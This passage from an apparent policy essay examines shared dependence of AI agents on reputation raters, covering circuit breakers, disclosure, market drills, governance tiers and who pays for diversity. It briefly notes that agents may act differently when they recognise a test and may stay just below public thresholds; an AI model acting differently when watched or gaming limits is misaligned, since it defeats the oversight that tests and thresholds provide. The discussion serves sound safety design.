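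Reid and colleagues suggest *circuit breakers*, which pause or slow activity when it passes a set threshold, as stock exchanges do. For example, a platform could slow all departures from a provider once 20% of its customers had left within an hour. The thresholds are hard to choose, and Reid and colleagues want platforms to keep some secret so that agents can't stay just below them. A fixed, public threshold would also give agents a reason to leave before it was reached.

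A pause helps only if it comes before the harm, and most blockchain payments can't be reversed. Nagaraj and Lee prove that in their model, no amount of monitoring or intervention lowers the risk from an irreversible action that review can't intercept, and only measures taken beforehand do. For agents that prepay, a limit on exposure should therefore come before any alarm.

### Disclosure and drills

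None of these designs shows how many agents depend on a given score. The 2010 principles called for banks to disclose their reliance on ratings, and operators of AI agents could do the same. A useful disclosure would cover which raters an operator uses, what cut-offs it applies, what happens when a score is missing, and how much prepaid work depends on each rater. A platform could combine these disclosures to estimate how many customers a provider would lose if its score fell to a given level.

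Publishing everything would also help attackers. If 600 agents announce a cut-off of 90, an attacker knows what score it needs and how much it could gain by reaching it. Operators could instead report in confidence to the platform or to a regulator, which would publish only totals, but they would then have to trust the platform with commercially sensitive information.

A drill could reveal what disclosure misses, such as a forgotten default. In a test copy of the market, the organiser lowers a popular provider's score from 91 to 89 and records how many agents leave and where they go. If all 1,000 leave for the next-best provider and it has room for only 200, 800 agents have no provider for their jobs. The organiser then restores the score and counts how many agents return. Other drills could remove all scores for a day or make every provider look bad at once.

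Reid and colleagues recommend similar joint tests in a shared environment that resembles the real one. An operator that can't get others to take part can simulate their agents, but the results then depend on its guesses about how those agents behave. Test results go out of date as the agents and the market change. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so Reid and colleagues suggest varying what agents are told about whether anyone is watching.

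### Who can act

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by how much governance the interacting agents share, and this largely determines which of the designs are possible.

| Who governs the agents | Who can act | Measures available |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs them all | That organisation | Vary models and raters, check results against the original task, return to an earlier working state |
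| Several organisations accept common rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared environment | Delays, circuit breakers, joint tests, shared reports of incidents |
| Nobody governs the whole | Each organisation for its own agents only, unless many cooperate | Limits on exposure, refusal to use untrusted infrastructure, voluntary standards |

A company that runs 1,000 purchasing agents can immediately give them sliding limits and three raters. The operator of a marketplace with common rules can impose a delay on everyone, but may not be able to see which raters the participants' agents consult. ERC-8004 belongs mostly in the last row because the standard can't require anyone to use several raters, and nobody can order all the agents that read it to pause.

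Reid and colleagues describe a danger in such open settings in which many agents act independently on the same market or reputation signal, and each agent's action becomes part of the signal that the next one reads. They also report that no reputation system in use in August 2026 both resisted false identities and corrected for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise reviews. They add that no one could stop a failure spreading across several platforms, and that it was unclear whether an operator that tried would have legal protection. AgentValve addresses false identities, but it is a prototype that Zhang and colleagues ran on a local test network.

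There is still little official guidance on shared dependence. The framework lists optional measures, so it sets no limit on how many agents should rely on one rater. The guidance it cites from Singapore, and from Australia's cyber-intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners, is for organisations governing their own agents. Outside official guidance, Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, suggests that diversity may be worth building into agent economies, but leaves the question open.

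### Who pays for stability

Even when an operator can act, it may have no reason to. Suppose 1,000 operators run one agent each, and a failure of their common rater would cost them $200,000 in total. Using a second rater costs an operator $1 a year and lowers the chance of that failure by 0.001 percentage points. That reduction is worth $2 to the group but only a fifth of a cent to the operator, so no operator pays for a second rater, even though the group would reduce its expected loss by $2,000 if all of them spent the $1.

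Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. In their model, operators that decide separately spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the harm each one's failure can spread to the others. Reid and colleagues find a similar problem with shared resources, where operators that show restraint lose out to those that don't. They conclude that restraint won't work if it is voluntary and that the common rules have to require it.

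A large operator has a better reason to pay for second raters. With the same figures, an operator that runs 500 of the 1,000 agents would spend $500 on them and save $500 in expected losses, so it would break even. An insurer that covers most of the agents would gain more than it spent, and could charge higher premiums to customers that rely on one rater. But an economy with one dominant operator or insurer has a different concentration of risk.

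Platforms and software developers may be able to do the most for the least money. A developer only has to change the default from a cut-off at 90 to a sliding limit once, and every operator that keeps the default benefits. The developer would have to choose that default carefully, because a mistake would also affect all of those operators.
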